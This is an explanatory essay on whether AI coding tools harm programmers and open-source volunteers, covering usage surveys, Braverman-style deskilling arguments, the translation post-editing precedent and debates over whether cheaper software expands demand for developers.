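# Are AI coding tools anti-worker? Labour and open-source objections, and the evidence

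## What AI coding tools do and what "anti-worker" means

In December 2025 Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known free licences for text and images, stopped accepting AI-generated code in its open-source projects. It explained in *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025) that the tools benefited neither the projects nor the person using them. *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating* (2026), a Mozilla.ai company blog post, argued instead that open-source projects should accept such code under a policy of openness about its use.

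AI coding tools are programs that write or change computer code in response to what a person types. They run on language models, which learn to continue text plausibly from very large amounts of text, including public code. Since 2021 the tools have progressed from completing a line of code to carrying out whole tasks. Programmers, unions and the volunteers who write much of the world's open-source software disagree about whether the tools help or harm the people who do the work. "Anti-worker" is a loose term for that harm and covers several accusations, which need different kinds of evidence.

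### From finishing a line to finishing a task

Code editors have offered completions since the 1990s, but at first they could suggest only names that already existed in the program. *Vibe Coding*, a research review (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), dates the move beyond this to 2021, when OpenAI trained a language model called Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public projects on GitHub, the largest site for storing code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt. GitHub Copilot, a product built on Codex, appeared as a preview in June 2021 and went on general release a year later. It proposed the next few lines to the programmer, who could accept them or keep typing.

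Starting in 2023, editors such as Cursor added chat, which let a programmer describe a change in English, read the proposed code and accept or reject it. Early Copilot and these chat editors are called coding assistants because a person still writes the program and sees each piece of code as it goes in.

A coding agent told that a report drops its last row, for example, searches the project for the code that builds the report, edits it, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it needs help. Michels and colleagues place the shift to agents in 2024 and 2025. The shift went further in February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger coding models and engineers at large technology companies said they had stopped writing code themselves (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*). As of late 2026, agents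 often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

The term "vibe coding" comes up constantly in these disputes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined it in February 2025 for programming in which a person checks whether the result runs but never reads the code. Michels and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's distinction, under which someone who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote all of it. Many objections to AI-written code are about code that nobody has read.

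### How much the tools are used

Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools of any kind in 2023, when the question-and-answer site first asked about them in its yearly survey. Use of agents alone has since risen well above that. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use, with 37% of respondents using agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers alone, the figure was 40%.

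Some of that gap probably comes from the months between the two surveys, since use was rising fast that year, and some from who answered. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents to Stack Overflow's yearly survey are not a random sample. They choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on the company's own site, blog or mailing list. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers, but it also sells coding agents. Together, the two surveys suggest that between two-fifths and two-thirds of developers used agents every day by the middle of 2026.

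Developers who use an agent daily may still write most of their code by hand, so JetBrains also asked how much of their code agents write. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that on average about 47% of their code was written entirely by agents, 38% by themselves with some AI assistance, and 27% by themselves with none. (The shares add up to more than 100% because developers picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Only about 22% of developers left more than four-fifths of their code to agents. That share was twice as high in East Asia as in Europe, and higher among senior developers than juniors.

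The share is much higher at the companies that build the models. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code that went into the company's products in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The French trade publication LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) that the figure was 90% by October, when Anthropic published the documents for its stock-market listing.

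Such percentages depend heavily on which code is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an earlier claim of 90%, the AI safety group Redwood Research examined it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and guessed that the share was nearer 50% for lines that entered the company's shared code, and closer to 90% only if single-use scripts were included. Both numbers are out of date, but the ambiguity remains. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to the share of work it does, because writing code is only one part of making software.

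### Writing, review and release

A programmer at a company usually works on a private copy of the code and submits each finished change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared version. Automatic tests run on the change, and a colleague reviews it, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. The change is then "merged" into the shared version. Later the company releases the new version to its users and has to keep it running. Reviewers look for mistakes that tests miss, and they also learn how the program works, which they need to know when it breaks.

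Agents have sped up the first of these steps far more than the others. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that developers mostly used AI to generate code in areas they knew (67%) and to find faults (61%); only 20% used it to release software or to run it and fix it once it was live. The extra code then has to wait for a person to review it. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the pressure this puts on teams, and Michels and colleagues cite activity logs from software teams in which the time spent on review rose by 441%.

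Suppose writing code takes a third of the time between an idea and its release. An agent that wrote the code instantly would shorten that time by at most a third, and by less if reviewers then had more to read. Pass-through is the share of a gain in code written that shows up as finished software or as a change in employment, and most claims about jobs depend on its size.

### How open source works

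Open source is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share under a public licence. Some licences require little more than crediting the authors. Others, called copyleft licences, require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Companies build their products on open-source code, so paid programmers depend every day on code that strangers maintain.

Open-source maintainers decide what goes into a project, and many are volunteers, as Information Age's *The Australians fighting AI slop in open source code* notes. Anyone can propose a change by sending a pull request, which someone must review before the project accepts it. Reviewing a beginner's work often takes a maintainer longer than doing the work alone, but maintainers have accepted this because some beginners stay. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes how newcomers used to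 learn a project slowly and could eventually become trusted maintainers. It questions whether someone who merely points an AI tool at the project will learn or care enough to do the same.

All this happens on hosting sites, which store a project's code and the discussions about it. Microsoft's GitHub, which also sells Copilot, has 180 million users, according to The Stack (2026). Codeberg and SourceHut are smaller alternatives. Maintainers who dislike GitHub's AI features can move their project elsewhere, but it will be harder for newcomers to find.

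### Five charges and what would test them

The first accusation is that the tools reduce jobs. Displacement, a fall in the demand for people's work because a machine does it, can happen without layoffs if firms stop hiring beginners. Whether faster coding causes displacement depends on how much more software people want. If each programmer produces twice as much, a firm needs half as many programmers for the same output, and employment holds only if demand doubles too. The accusation would be supported if employment or hiring fell after adoption at firms that use the tools heavily, compared with similar firms that do not. Steady or growing headcount at the heavy users would count against it.

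Executives' statements are weak evidence in either direction. In *What do coders do after AI?*, the technologist and writer Dash (2026) argues that plenty of companies use "AI" as a pretext for layoffs that the owners wanted anyway. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) quotes Amodei, whose company sells Claude, as saying that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers".

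Deskilling, the charge that the tools erode skill, can mean that workers lose an ability because they stop practising it, or that employers redesign jobs to require less ability. To test the first, one would check whether people who have relied on the tools for months perform worse without them than similar people who have not, and whether beginners learn less. To test the second, one would look for employers filling the same posts with less experienced, lower-paid people. Dash expects this, with lower-paid product staff handing coding tasks to AI. The charge would fail if unaided performance held up, or if pay and required experience stayed level while the work moved towards design and review. If people forget something they no longer need, they have lost a skill, but the loss harms them only if the skill still matters, for instance for checking what an agent has written.

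A third complaint is that the tools give employers more control over workers. An employer can require their use, count how often each person uses them, and raise targets to match. Evidence for this complaint would be employers imposing rules without consultation, tying monitoring to appraisals, or demanding more output for the same pay. Evidence against it would be programmers choosing when to use an agent and keeping some of the time it saves, or using agents to leave their jobs and work for themselves. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the share of respondents working alone rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year. The company presents this as people finding freedom, but the rise is hard to interpret because people who cannot find a job also work alone.

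Another objection concerns consent and pay, because the makers of the tools trained them on code that programmers had published for other purposes. This objection would stand even if nobody lost a job. The legal part of it would gain support if training, or the code that the models produce, broke licence conditions such as credit or copyleft, and it would weaken if courts held that the licences or copyright law allow the use. Michels and colleagues describe the copyright position as unsettled. The moral part, which a court cannot settle, is whether the programmers would have agreed and whether they had any practical way to refuse. Programmers' own views matter here, and Dash suggests that half a century of freely sharing code has made them less hostile than writers or illustrators are.

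The last charge is that the tools damage the volunteer communities programmers rely on. An agent can produce a plausible pull request with little effort from the person using it, but someone still has to read it. Lucy Liu, a Sydney developer, told Information Age that AI "has made our job harder". Signs of damage would include maintainers spending more hours on contributions they reject, fewer newcomers staying, and projects closing or losing the people who run them. Evidence against the charge would include more accepted fixes per hour of review and a steady supply of new maintainers. A rise in pull requests would not be evidence for either side.

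### The tool and the employer

A defender can answer each of these charges by blaming whoever deployed the tool, and is often right. A firm whose programmers become faster can dismiss some of them, build more, or shorten the week, and the software doesn't determine which. Comparing the same tool under different managers can show whether the tool or the firm's policy is responsible. If juniors keep learning at a firm that gives them time to study the agent's code but stop learning at one that doesn't, the policy causes the harm. An effect that appears under every policy comes from the tool itself.

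This reply has limits. A model's makers chose its training data before any employer bought it, so the objection about consent applies to them. The tool itself makes pull requests easy to produce, although a person who sends fifty without reading them has also made a choice. If competition pushes nearly every employer to the same decision, it is still a choice, but that is little comfort to the programmer.

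### Who objects and who defends

The objectors include open-source maintainers, organisations such as Creative Commons, and people trying to organise the industry. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) lists AI among Silicon Valley employees' new reasons to unionise. The companies that sell the tools defend them, but so do most of the people who use them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 62% of respondents viewed AI tools favourably and about 21% unfavourably. The survey also found that 33% were unhappy at work and only 22% were happy, so people can apparently like the tools and still dislike what is happening to their jobs.

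Some of the best-informed people hold both positions. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-generated ones overwhelmed the project's maintainers. In the talk that Michels and colleagues describe, he also praised AI in skilled hands for finding deep flaws that earlier tools had all missed. Dash expects employers to use the tools ruthlessly against programmers who took up the work as a stable career. But he also says that in coding, unlike in the arts, the tools take away the drudgery and leave the human part. He urges programmers to build things with them outside the companies that are laying people off.

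## The case that AI tools deskill programmers

Most arguments that AI tools deskill programmers derive from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a book about factories and offices. Braverman, an American socialist who had worked as a coppersmith and in the steel industry, argued that employers tend to take skill out of jobs because this makes labour cheaper and easier to control.

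### Braverman's argument

An employment contract sets a worker's hours but leaves open how much work those hours will produce. Skilled workers usually know better than their manager how long a job takes, which lets them set the pace. Braverman's main example is Frederick Taylor, who became a gang boss at the Midvale steelworks around 1880 and found that the machinists had agreed to produce about a third of what they could. Taylor fought them for nearly three years. He trained unskilled labourers to run the lathes, but at first they joined the slowdown too.

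Taylor concluded that managers needed to hold the knowledge themselves. Over 26 years he tested the twelve variables that affect metal cutting, such as lathe speed and tool shape, and built a slide rule from the results. Planners could then use it to work out the best settings, and the machinists had to follow their instructions. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution and regards it as the key to Taylor's system.

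Once planning has moved to an office, the employer can divide the remaining work and hire lower-paid people for some of the parts. The mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832 why this saves money. Someone who does a whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and earns that wage even while doing the easy parts. Suppose a programmer on $100 an hour spends two hours a day on design and six on routine coding. The day costs the employer $800, but would cost only $440 if someone on $40 an hour did the coding. Braverman's own example is early American meatpacking, which had more than thirty specialties at twenty rates of pay. The best-paid men made only the most delicate cuts.

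Braverman expected skill to polarise rather than fall on average, which people who cite him often leave out. He thought a few people would understand the whole process and most would understand very little of it. He did not blame machinery for this. A modern pin machine reunites the eighteen operations that Adam Smith's pin-makers divided among themselves, and Braverman thought a group of workers could run, repair and improve such machines together, but that employers' interest in cheap labour prevented it.

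Braverman believed that employers had already deskilled computing work, as they had machine-shop work. In the 1940s and early 1950s, the people who ran punched-card equipment learned every machine and wired in its instructions themselves. Employers then split the work into grades, with systems analysts at the top and key punch operators near the bottom. By 1974, in his account, most programmers translated other people's designs into code, a job that took a few months to learn.

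### Kraft and the programmers of the 1970s

The sociologist Philip Kraft found in *Pushing Professionalism* (1974) that programmers were hard to manage because most managers could not tell a good program from a bad one and had to take what the programmer offered. Attempts to reorganise the work had only partly succeeded. Employers were therefore trying to break programming into graded jobs and present the grades as a professional career, so that programmers who wanted promotion would police themselves.

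Kraft's 1977 book, *Programmers and Managers*, went further, calling structured programming, the practice of building programs from a few standard patterns, the centrepiece of management's efforts to deskill programmers. Kraft thought that having fewer patterns gave programmers less discretion and made them more interchangeable, and that ready-made programs and high-level languages also contributed to deskilling. Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, published a similar argument two years later.

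Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of structured programming, reviewed Kraft's book with contempt. Dijkstra (1978), in *A book review*, objected that it offered almost no evidence. He wrote that competent programmers were so scarce that he couldn't believe any manager he had met would replace experienced ones with cheaper beginners. He argued that programming now needed more skill, because machines had taken over the clerical part, the difficult part remained, and society kept asking for more ambitious software.

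Dijkstra was defending his own method, but he turned out to be mostly right. *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a column in Communications of the ACM, reviews the dispute about three decades later and finds that most of the predictions were wrong. Software had become more complex, and managers still could not make maintaining old programs routine. The column agrees with Kraft only that managers backed such methods partly to gain control. A historical paper, *Letting the computer boys take over*, also describes a conflict between programmers' craft habits and managers' "scientific" methods.

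Braverman's critics in sociology made the related objections that he neglected jobs that gained skill, that he paid too little attention to workers' resistance, and that Taylor's system was only one way to manage. Managers also want products that work, and may get them by leaving skilled people alone. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a survey of this literature for researchers who study how people use computers, adds the charge that the theory romanticises craft work. In his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, John Bellamy Foster replied to critics that deskilling is a general tendency that other forces may modify.

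Other forces can always mask a tendency towards deskilling, so it is hard to test for except in a particular trade at a particular time. For programmers, the 1970s version of the deskilling claim failed because structured programming standardised code but did not write it, so employers still needed people who could program. Coding agents weaken that constraint, so the reason the claim failed may no longer hold.

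### Newport on skill, Dash on power

In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, the computer scientist Cal Newport applies Braverman's deskilling argument to coding agents. He was responding to Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's agent Claude Code, who had described running five copies of it at once, checking and redirecting their work. Newport argues that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code from scratch, so an industry that worked this way would have fewer and worse-paid jobs, and he expects its software to be less stable. He accepts that many developers find AI useful, but objects to the idea that simply assigning work to agents is the natural next step.

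The argument depends on Newport's claim that managing agents takes less skill, for which he gives no evidence. One reader answered that specifying an application rigorously is hard, and that people who can do it while running tens of agents will earn more. Another agreed with Newport but thought programmers would have to use agents anyway, because each gains an advantage over colleagues by using them, even if programmers as a group lose.

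Cherny's way of working also differs from what Braverman described. Taylor's machinists still ran their lathes but no longer planned the work, whereas Cherny does the planning and leaves the coding to AI. Braverman's argument fits programmers like him only if someone else takes over the planning too, or if their employer sets the pace. Some programmers say their employers are setting the pace. Haldar, in *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, quotes a New York Times report in which Amazon engineers said managers were pushing them to use AI. Some coders there compared their jobs to warehouse work, though others welcomed the change.

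In *Vibe Coding: Empowering and Imprisoning*, Anil Dash (2025) is more concerned with programmers' power than with their skill. He argues that investors put billions into AI that writes code because they wanted to weaken programmers and cut their pay. Programmers at big technology companies had been using their strong position to improve conditions for the people around them and to press employers on social issues. As evidence that the plan worked, Dash cites more than half a million layoffs in American technology since November 2022 and a five-year low in job listings for software engineers.

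Those figures don't establish a motive. Investors had an ordinary commercial reason to fund a product that millions of programmers would pay for, and Dash cites no document or witness showing that they were thinking about wages. But his argument doesn't depend on motive, because if an employer can get the same software from fewer people, each of them has less leverage, whatever the investors intended. *What AI is doing to developers* (2025), an essay by an open-source developer, describes a different loss of power, in which programmers who used to own their tools now rent the ability to work from companies that can raise the price.

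### Three claims about skill

Critics worry that programmers will forget their skills, that employers will redesign the job, and that beginners will never learn the work. Any of these could happen without the others, and each would have different effects.

| Claim | Ability | Pay | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker forgets | Experienced programmers do worse without the tool the longer they have relied on it | Little change while the tool works, then a premium for people who kept the skill | Little change in numbers, but more tests of candidates without AI |
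| The employer redesigns the job | No change needed, since skilled people may simply use less of their skill | Lower for the same post, with a wider gap between the few who design and the many who check | Lower requirements and fewer experienced people per project |
| The next generation never learns | Newcomers know less than their predecessors did after the same number of years | Higher for senior programmers as they become scarce | Fewer beginners now, unfilled senior posts later |

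A rise in senior pay would therefore support the worry about beginners but count against the worry about redesign. Critics who make both arguments need to say which effect they expect to be larger or to come first.

### What a programmer forgets

Programmers who hand work to an agent may never learn the resulting code well. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. When the participants later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. This shows a gap in their knowledge of one program, but not whether they lost any skill they had before.

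Defenders can reply that people have always forgotten what they no longer use, and that much of programming is detail that goes out of date anyway. Dash, for example, stopped coding regularly, lost touch with current web tools, and could build little in his free time until AI supplied the syntax he no longer knew. He still understood the fundamentals, so the gaps in his knowledge mattered little once he had the tool.

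The reply is much weaker for the ability to spot faults in code, a skill that supervising an agent still requires. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of developers who supervise agents, found that maintaining an understanding of code they hadn't written was a separate demand of the job. They did so by following the agent's work as it happened and reviewing the results. This gives programmers regular practice at reading code, which they don't get if they accept whatever passes the tests. How much of the skill they lose probably depends a good deal on whether their employer allows time for the reading.

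### Paying less for checking

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), a position paper about freelancers, describes how redesign could lower pay. In this account, clients take routine work straight to an AI tool, then hire a freelancer to correct the faulty output for less than they once paid for original work. Repairs take up the hours in which the freelancer used to build skill, so redesign also leads to forgetting. Even the repair work shrinks as the models improve. Rajpal bases the account of clients partly on interviews from an unfinished study, but also cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of equal quality because they thought it had taken less effort.

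Translators went through this change earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly sent them machine drafts to correct, a task known as post-editing. For *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) collected 370 responses from freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, about 40% less. Average hourly rates were much closer, at roughly €35 and €33, but they come from only five and seven people. Swiss freelancers who worked directly for clients charged around 90 francs an hour both for post-editing and for revising a translation.

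A translator whose rate per word is cut by 40% must work about 67% faster to earn the same hourly pay. If her speed rises enough to outweigh a cut, she can earn more. The *Fair rate policy* of Translated, a translation company with an obvious interest in the matter, gives the example of a translator who earns €24 an hour for 600 words. With better machine drafts, she translates 900 words an hour and earns €30. Her rate per word falls by a sixth, her hourly pay rises by a quarter, and the buyer keeps the rest of the saving.

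The time saved varies with the draft. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, found that editing time fell by 3–4% for each additional point on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. The worst system gave editors the most work and led to the worst finished text. A flat discount will therefore underpay people who get bad drafts. Agencies also don't necessarily base the discount on effort. MultiLingual's *Post-editing MT* describes an early trial in which the company Translated let translators choose between full pay for translating 1,000 words and pay for fewer words if they edited a machine translation instead. The company first offered to pay editors for 500 words, then raised the offer step by step. This method finds the least that translators will accept, which depends on their other options as well as on the work.

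Braverman would not have expected an hourly gain to last. Taylor's pig-iron handlers earned 60% more than other labourers for working at his pace, and employers who adopted his methods cut such premiums whenever labour market conditions allowed. The evidence from translation is mixed. In 2024, a European industry survey found falling prices among freelancers for the first time, but about 70% of respondents to another survey that year said their rates had held steady or risen. Girletti and Lefer also found that most translators in both countries were satisfied with their work overall, although about half of those in Belgium were unhappy with their income.

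The precedent applies best to freelance programmers who charge by the job. Most programmers are salaried, so their employers have no per-word rate to cut. To pay less for checking, an employer must hold down raises or hire someone less experienced. The second option has become more realistic. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent as the main developer of a healthcare platform, now in live use, that she could not have built alone. Hers is a single case, chosen because it was extreme, but she did the planning that Newport assumes programmers will keep.

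The work also differs. A post-editor can compare the draft with the original text, while a programmer often has only a short request and must work out what the program should do in situations the request doesn't cover. But a programmer can run the code to see what it does, and a translator has no equivalent way to test a sentence.

Newport's critics have good evidence that checking code is difficult. Of about 200 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code from agents, and only 2% found that reviewing it was generally not challenging. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that such code often has correct syntax but does the wrong thing or is subtly insecure. Finding these faults can require knowledge of testing methods and the whole system's design that someone writing a single function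 wouldn't need. Moving from writing code to checking it may therefore raise the skill the job requires.

The job won't necessarily pay more. Rajpal makes this point about post-editing, where correcting fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch but still earns less, because buyers see it as tidying up. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. An employer whose reviewers can't keep up can pay for more expert reviewers or accept less careful review. The choice will depend partly on how soon bad review becomes visible. Customers notice a broken payment page within minutes, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

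### Where senior programmers come from

Employers used to pay beginners to do easy programming, and the beginners learned from it. Agents now do much of that work for less. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) argues that generative AI is eroding this route to seniority, and Dash asks who will be skilled enough to catch the models' errors. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing what agents produced.

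The industry could fail to produce experienced programmers even if every employer wanted them. Training costs money up front, and the person trained may leave for a competitor, so each firm would rather hire people another firm has trained. Agents make this old problem worse because a beginner's work no longer pays for much of the training. Firms have been hiring fewer junior programmers, although this does not show that those who do get hired learn less.

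The most persuasive answer is that beginners can learn in other ways if employers let them. They can ask the tool to explain its code, and firms can set work aside for them. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) recommends not automating tasks that build skills developers will need later. Employers seem to have more influence over this than beginners do. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), who found that junior developers alternate between relying on AI too much and cautiously avoiding it, and that company policy shapes their freedom to choose more than their own preferences do.

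A shortage of senior programmers might correct itself, since higher pay would draw in beginners and give firms a reason to train them, but only if beginners believe in the career. Among translators with less than two years' experience, the share who thought freelancing offered a viable long-term career fell from 69% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, according to the European surveys that Girletti and Lefer cite.

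Braverman also described a trade in which the correction never came. American restaurant owners in the early 1970s said they bought frozen meals because skilled cooks were scarce and expensive, but kitchen wages were among the lowest in any industry. As the skill became rarer, the case for frozen food grew stronger. One chain told an applicant that it needed no cooks, only "thawer-outers". Software firms that run short of senior programmers could likewise buy better agents instead of training people. If those agents can check their own work by then, customers may lose little, and most of the harm will be to the people who would have had the careers.

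## The case that AI tools expand developers' work

Defenders of AI coding tools think the tools expand developers' work because people would use far more software if it cost less. Frozen meals, by contrast, changed who cooked in American restaurants but didn't make people eat many more dinners. Defenders also argue that the tools let developers take on work they couldn't do before, and that a person still has to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

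### Work that used to be out of reach

Suppose a developer who has spent ten years working on web servers wants to fix a bug in an Android app. Learning the language and libraries might once have taken weeks, so the developer would have left the bug alone. An agent can supply those details in minutes, and the developer's general experience may be enough to judge whether the fix is right. Dash's return to coding followed this pattern.

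People with expertise outside programming can benefit too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a physicist who supervised an agent as it wrote scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. The physicist's expertise became more useful, though a programmer who might have had the job gained nothing.

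Much of what people build this way is probably small. Malo and colleagues report that among 13,338 people in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who build software in-house, 77% write small scripts and 63% make tools for their own team. Only about 19% said they were replacing products from paid vendors. Scripts that nobody would have paid a programmer to write don't put programmers out of work, but they also create few jobs.

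### Decide, execute, deliver

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, make the fullest argument that humans will keep doing the important parts of the job. They begin with layoffs that employers blamed on AI. Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap's cuts followed an activist investor's campaign for savings. New York asks employers to disclose on mass-layoff notices whether automation contributed. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices.

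Narayanan and Kapoor concede that firms may under-report, and that layoffs are the wrong measure anyway because firms adjust mostly by slowing hiring. They accept a Federal Reserve estimate that coders' employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that agents haven't replaced software teams because coding was never the main constraint, though estimates of how much of their time developers spend on it range from 9% to 61%. They divide the work into three layers. Engineers first decide what to build, which includes framing the problem and writing the specification. They execute that decision by designing and coding the software. Then they deliver it, which means testing it, fitting it into existing systems, maintaining it and answering for its failures. Deciding and delivering require a deep understanding of the code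 and the business, and engineers move back and forth between the layers during a project.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that developers who adopted successive AI tools wrote many times more code but published only about 30% more releases. They explain the gap with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is below 1, a shortage of human effort limits output however much code there is. They estimate it at 0.25. If code and human effort start with equal weight at one stage, that figure implies that unlimited code, without more human effort, would raise the stage's output by only 26%.

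Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outer layers to stay thick. Once AI can make a decision, competitors can delegate it too, so it no longer gives any company an advantage, and the valuable human decisions shift to harder questions. They don't expect those questions to run out, because software keeps getting more complex. They also think today's AI is too unreliable for a team to deliver critical code without testing and understanding it. If the technology improves, society can still choose to hold people accountable through norms, law and policy. Even instant, perfect coding would then change little, because AI has already cut most of the time spent in the coding layer.

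The weakest step is the claim that better AI will not by itself shrink the outer layers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that limits on what AI can do are not why these layers have resisted it. But unreliability is such a limit, and it is the reason they give for careful delivery today. If AI became reliable, the argument would rest on a choice that employers and legislators may not make. Demirer and colleagues are more cautious, and expect the constraint to loosen if AI produces code that needs less review or takes over later stages itself.

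The need for human accountability also doesn't determine how many people a firm needs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises the machine while it does the heavy lifting. But one crane operator moves loads that once took a gang of labourers. Similarly, if the valuable decisions move to higher levels, a few senior people may end up making them.

Some developers already delegate much of both outer layers to agents. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Under its instruction files, agents work on their own unless a question involves licences, publication or secrets. In 12 days the project grew to 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code. The typical application is rated only 50% ready for real work in the project's own roadmaps, which fits the view that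 delivery is the hard part. The agents also had existing products to copy, so people had already made most of the decisions about what to build.

Amjad Masad, the head of the coding-tool company Replit, told an audience that eventually "software engineering as a role sort of disappears", according to TIME. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons why this hasn't happened. Their title also says that it won't happen, but that prediction depends on either a lasting limit on AI or a political decision to keep people in charge.

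### Compilers as a precedent

Programmers have seen coding automated before. In the early 1950s, most of them wrote instructions in the computer's own numeric code or a thin shorthand for it. High-level languages such as FORTRAN then let them write one line that could replace many machine instructions, and programs called compilers translated those lines into machine code. Compilers took over a large part of programmers' daily work, yet American programmer employment grew from almost nothing around 1950 to millions today.

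Narayanan and Kapoor add that FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised hopes that ordinary people would soon write their own software. They say this never happened because the hard part was judgement, not syntax. Fred Brooks made a similar distinction 40 years ago in his essay "No Silver Bullet". He separated accidental complexity, which comes from clumsy tools and which better tools can remove, from essential complexity, which comes from the problem itself. In a passage quoted in *Let's talk about LLMs*, Brooks calls syntax errors "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems. Removing every accidental difficulty would make programmers ten times as productive only if those difficulties took up nine-tenths of their time.

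Some workers lost out in this precedent too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, separately from software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programmer jobs have been shrinking in number for years and pay much less than software engineering jobs. People who only translated designs into code did badly, much as Braverman would have predicted, while the occupation that combined design with coding grew.

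Agents differ from compilers in ways that could make the analogy fail. A compiler follows fixed rules, and programmers trust it enough that they rarely read the machine code. A language model can respond differently to the same request. *GenAI-based development platform* (2026) reports that an agent with a whole plan to carry out sometimes stopped partway through, and recommends using ordinary code to run the fixed steps. This difference creates work for people, who have to check what the agent did, but that work will shrink as agents become more reliable.

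Vague requests are a bigger problem for the analogy. A compiler needs a complete program, so the programmer must settle what happens in every case. An agent fills the gaps in a vague request itself, and may make design decisions that nobody notices. It therefore does some of the essential work that Brooks thought tools could not do. davidsj's *Jevons Inversion* raises the concern that earlier efficiency gains still required the same specialists, whereas this one may mostly remove the need for them.

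Compilers also arrived when the world had hardly any software, so demand for it had a lot of room to grow. Programmers may not benefit from as much growth in demand with AI tools.

### Whether cheaper software means more jobs

In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using in more places. Willison (2024) suggested that cheaper code might similarly raise demand for custom software, and therefore for engineers. Many people still hope so. In May 2026 GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, predicted "more software and builders than ever". Willison (2026) shared this optimism but warned that GitLab's business depended on the prediction being right.

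Whether AI tools expand developers' work depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of American textiles, steel and cars. For a long time automation increased employment in these industries, because lower prices brought in so many new buyers. Later, when people had most of what they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only slightly and jobs declined. On this evidence, software could follow the Jevons pattern for decades and then stop.

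Narayanan and Kapoor think software is nowhere near that point. People eat a fairly fixed amount of food, they note, while a modern car contains roughly a hundred million lines of code. Demand can also grow without anyone asking for a new product. A reader of *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* who runs a product search engine says colleagues now complain that it has "degraded". It works as well as it always did, but they now expect searches that understand context.

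So far there is clearer evidence of extra supply than of extra demand. Malo and colleagues found that growth in new packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, rose from about 1% a year to 23% after coding agents appeared in early 2025. However, Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in online stores without any rise in total use. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that consumer apps compete for a limited amount of attention, while businesses still have many processes they could turn into software. This is plausible, but public data covers private business software worse than any other kind.

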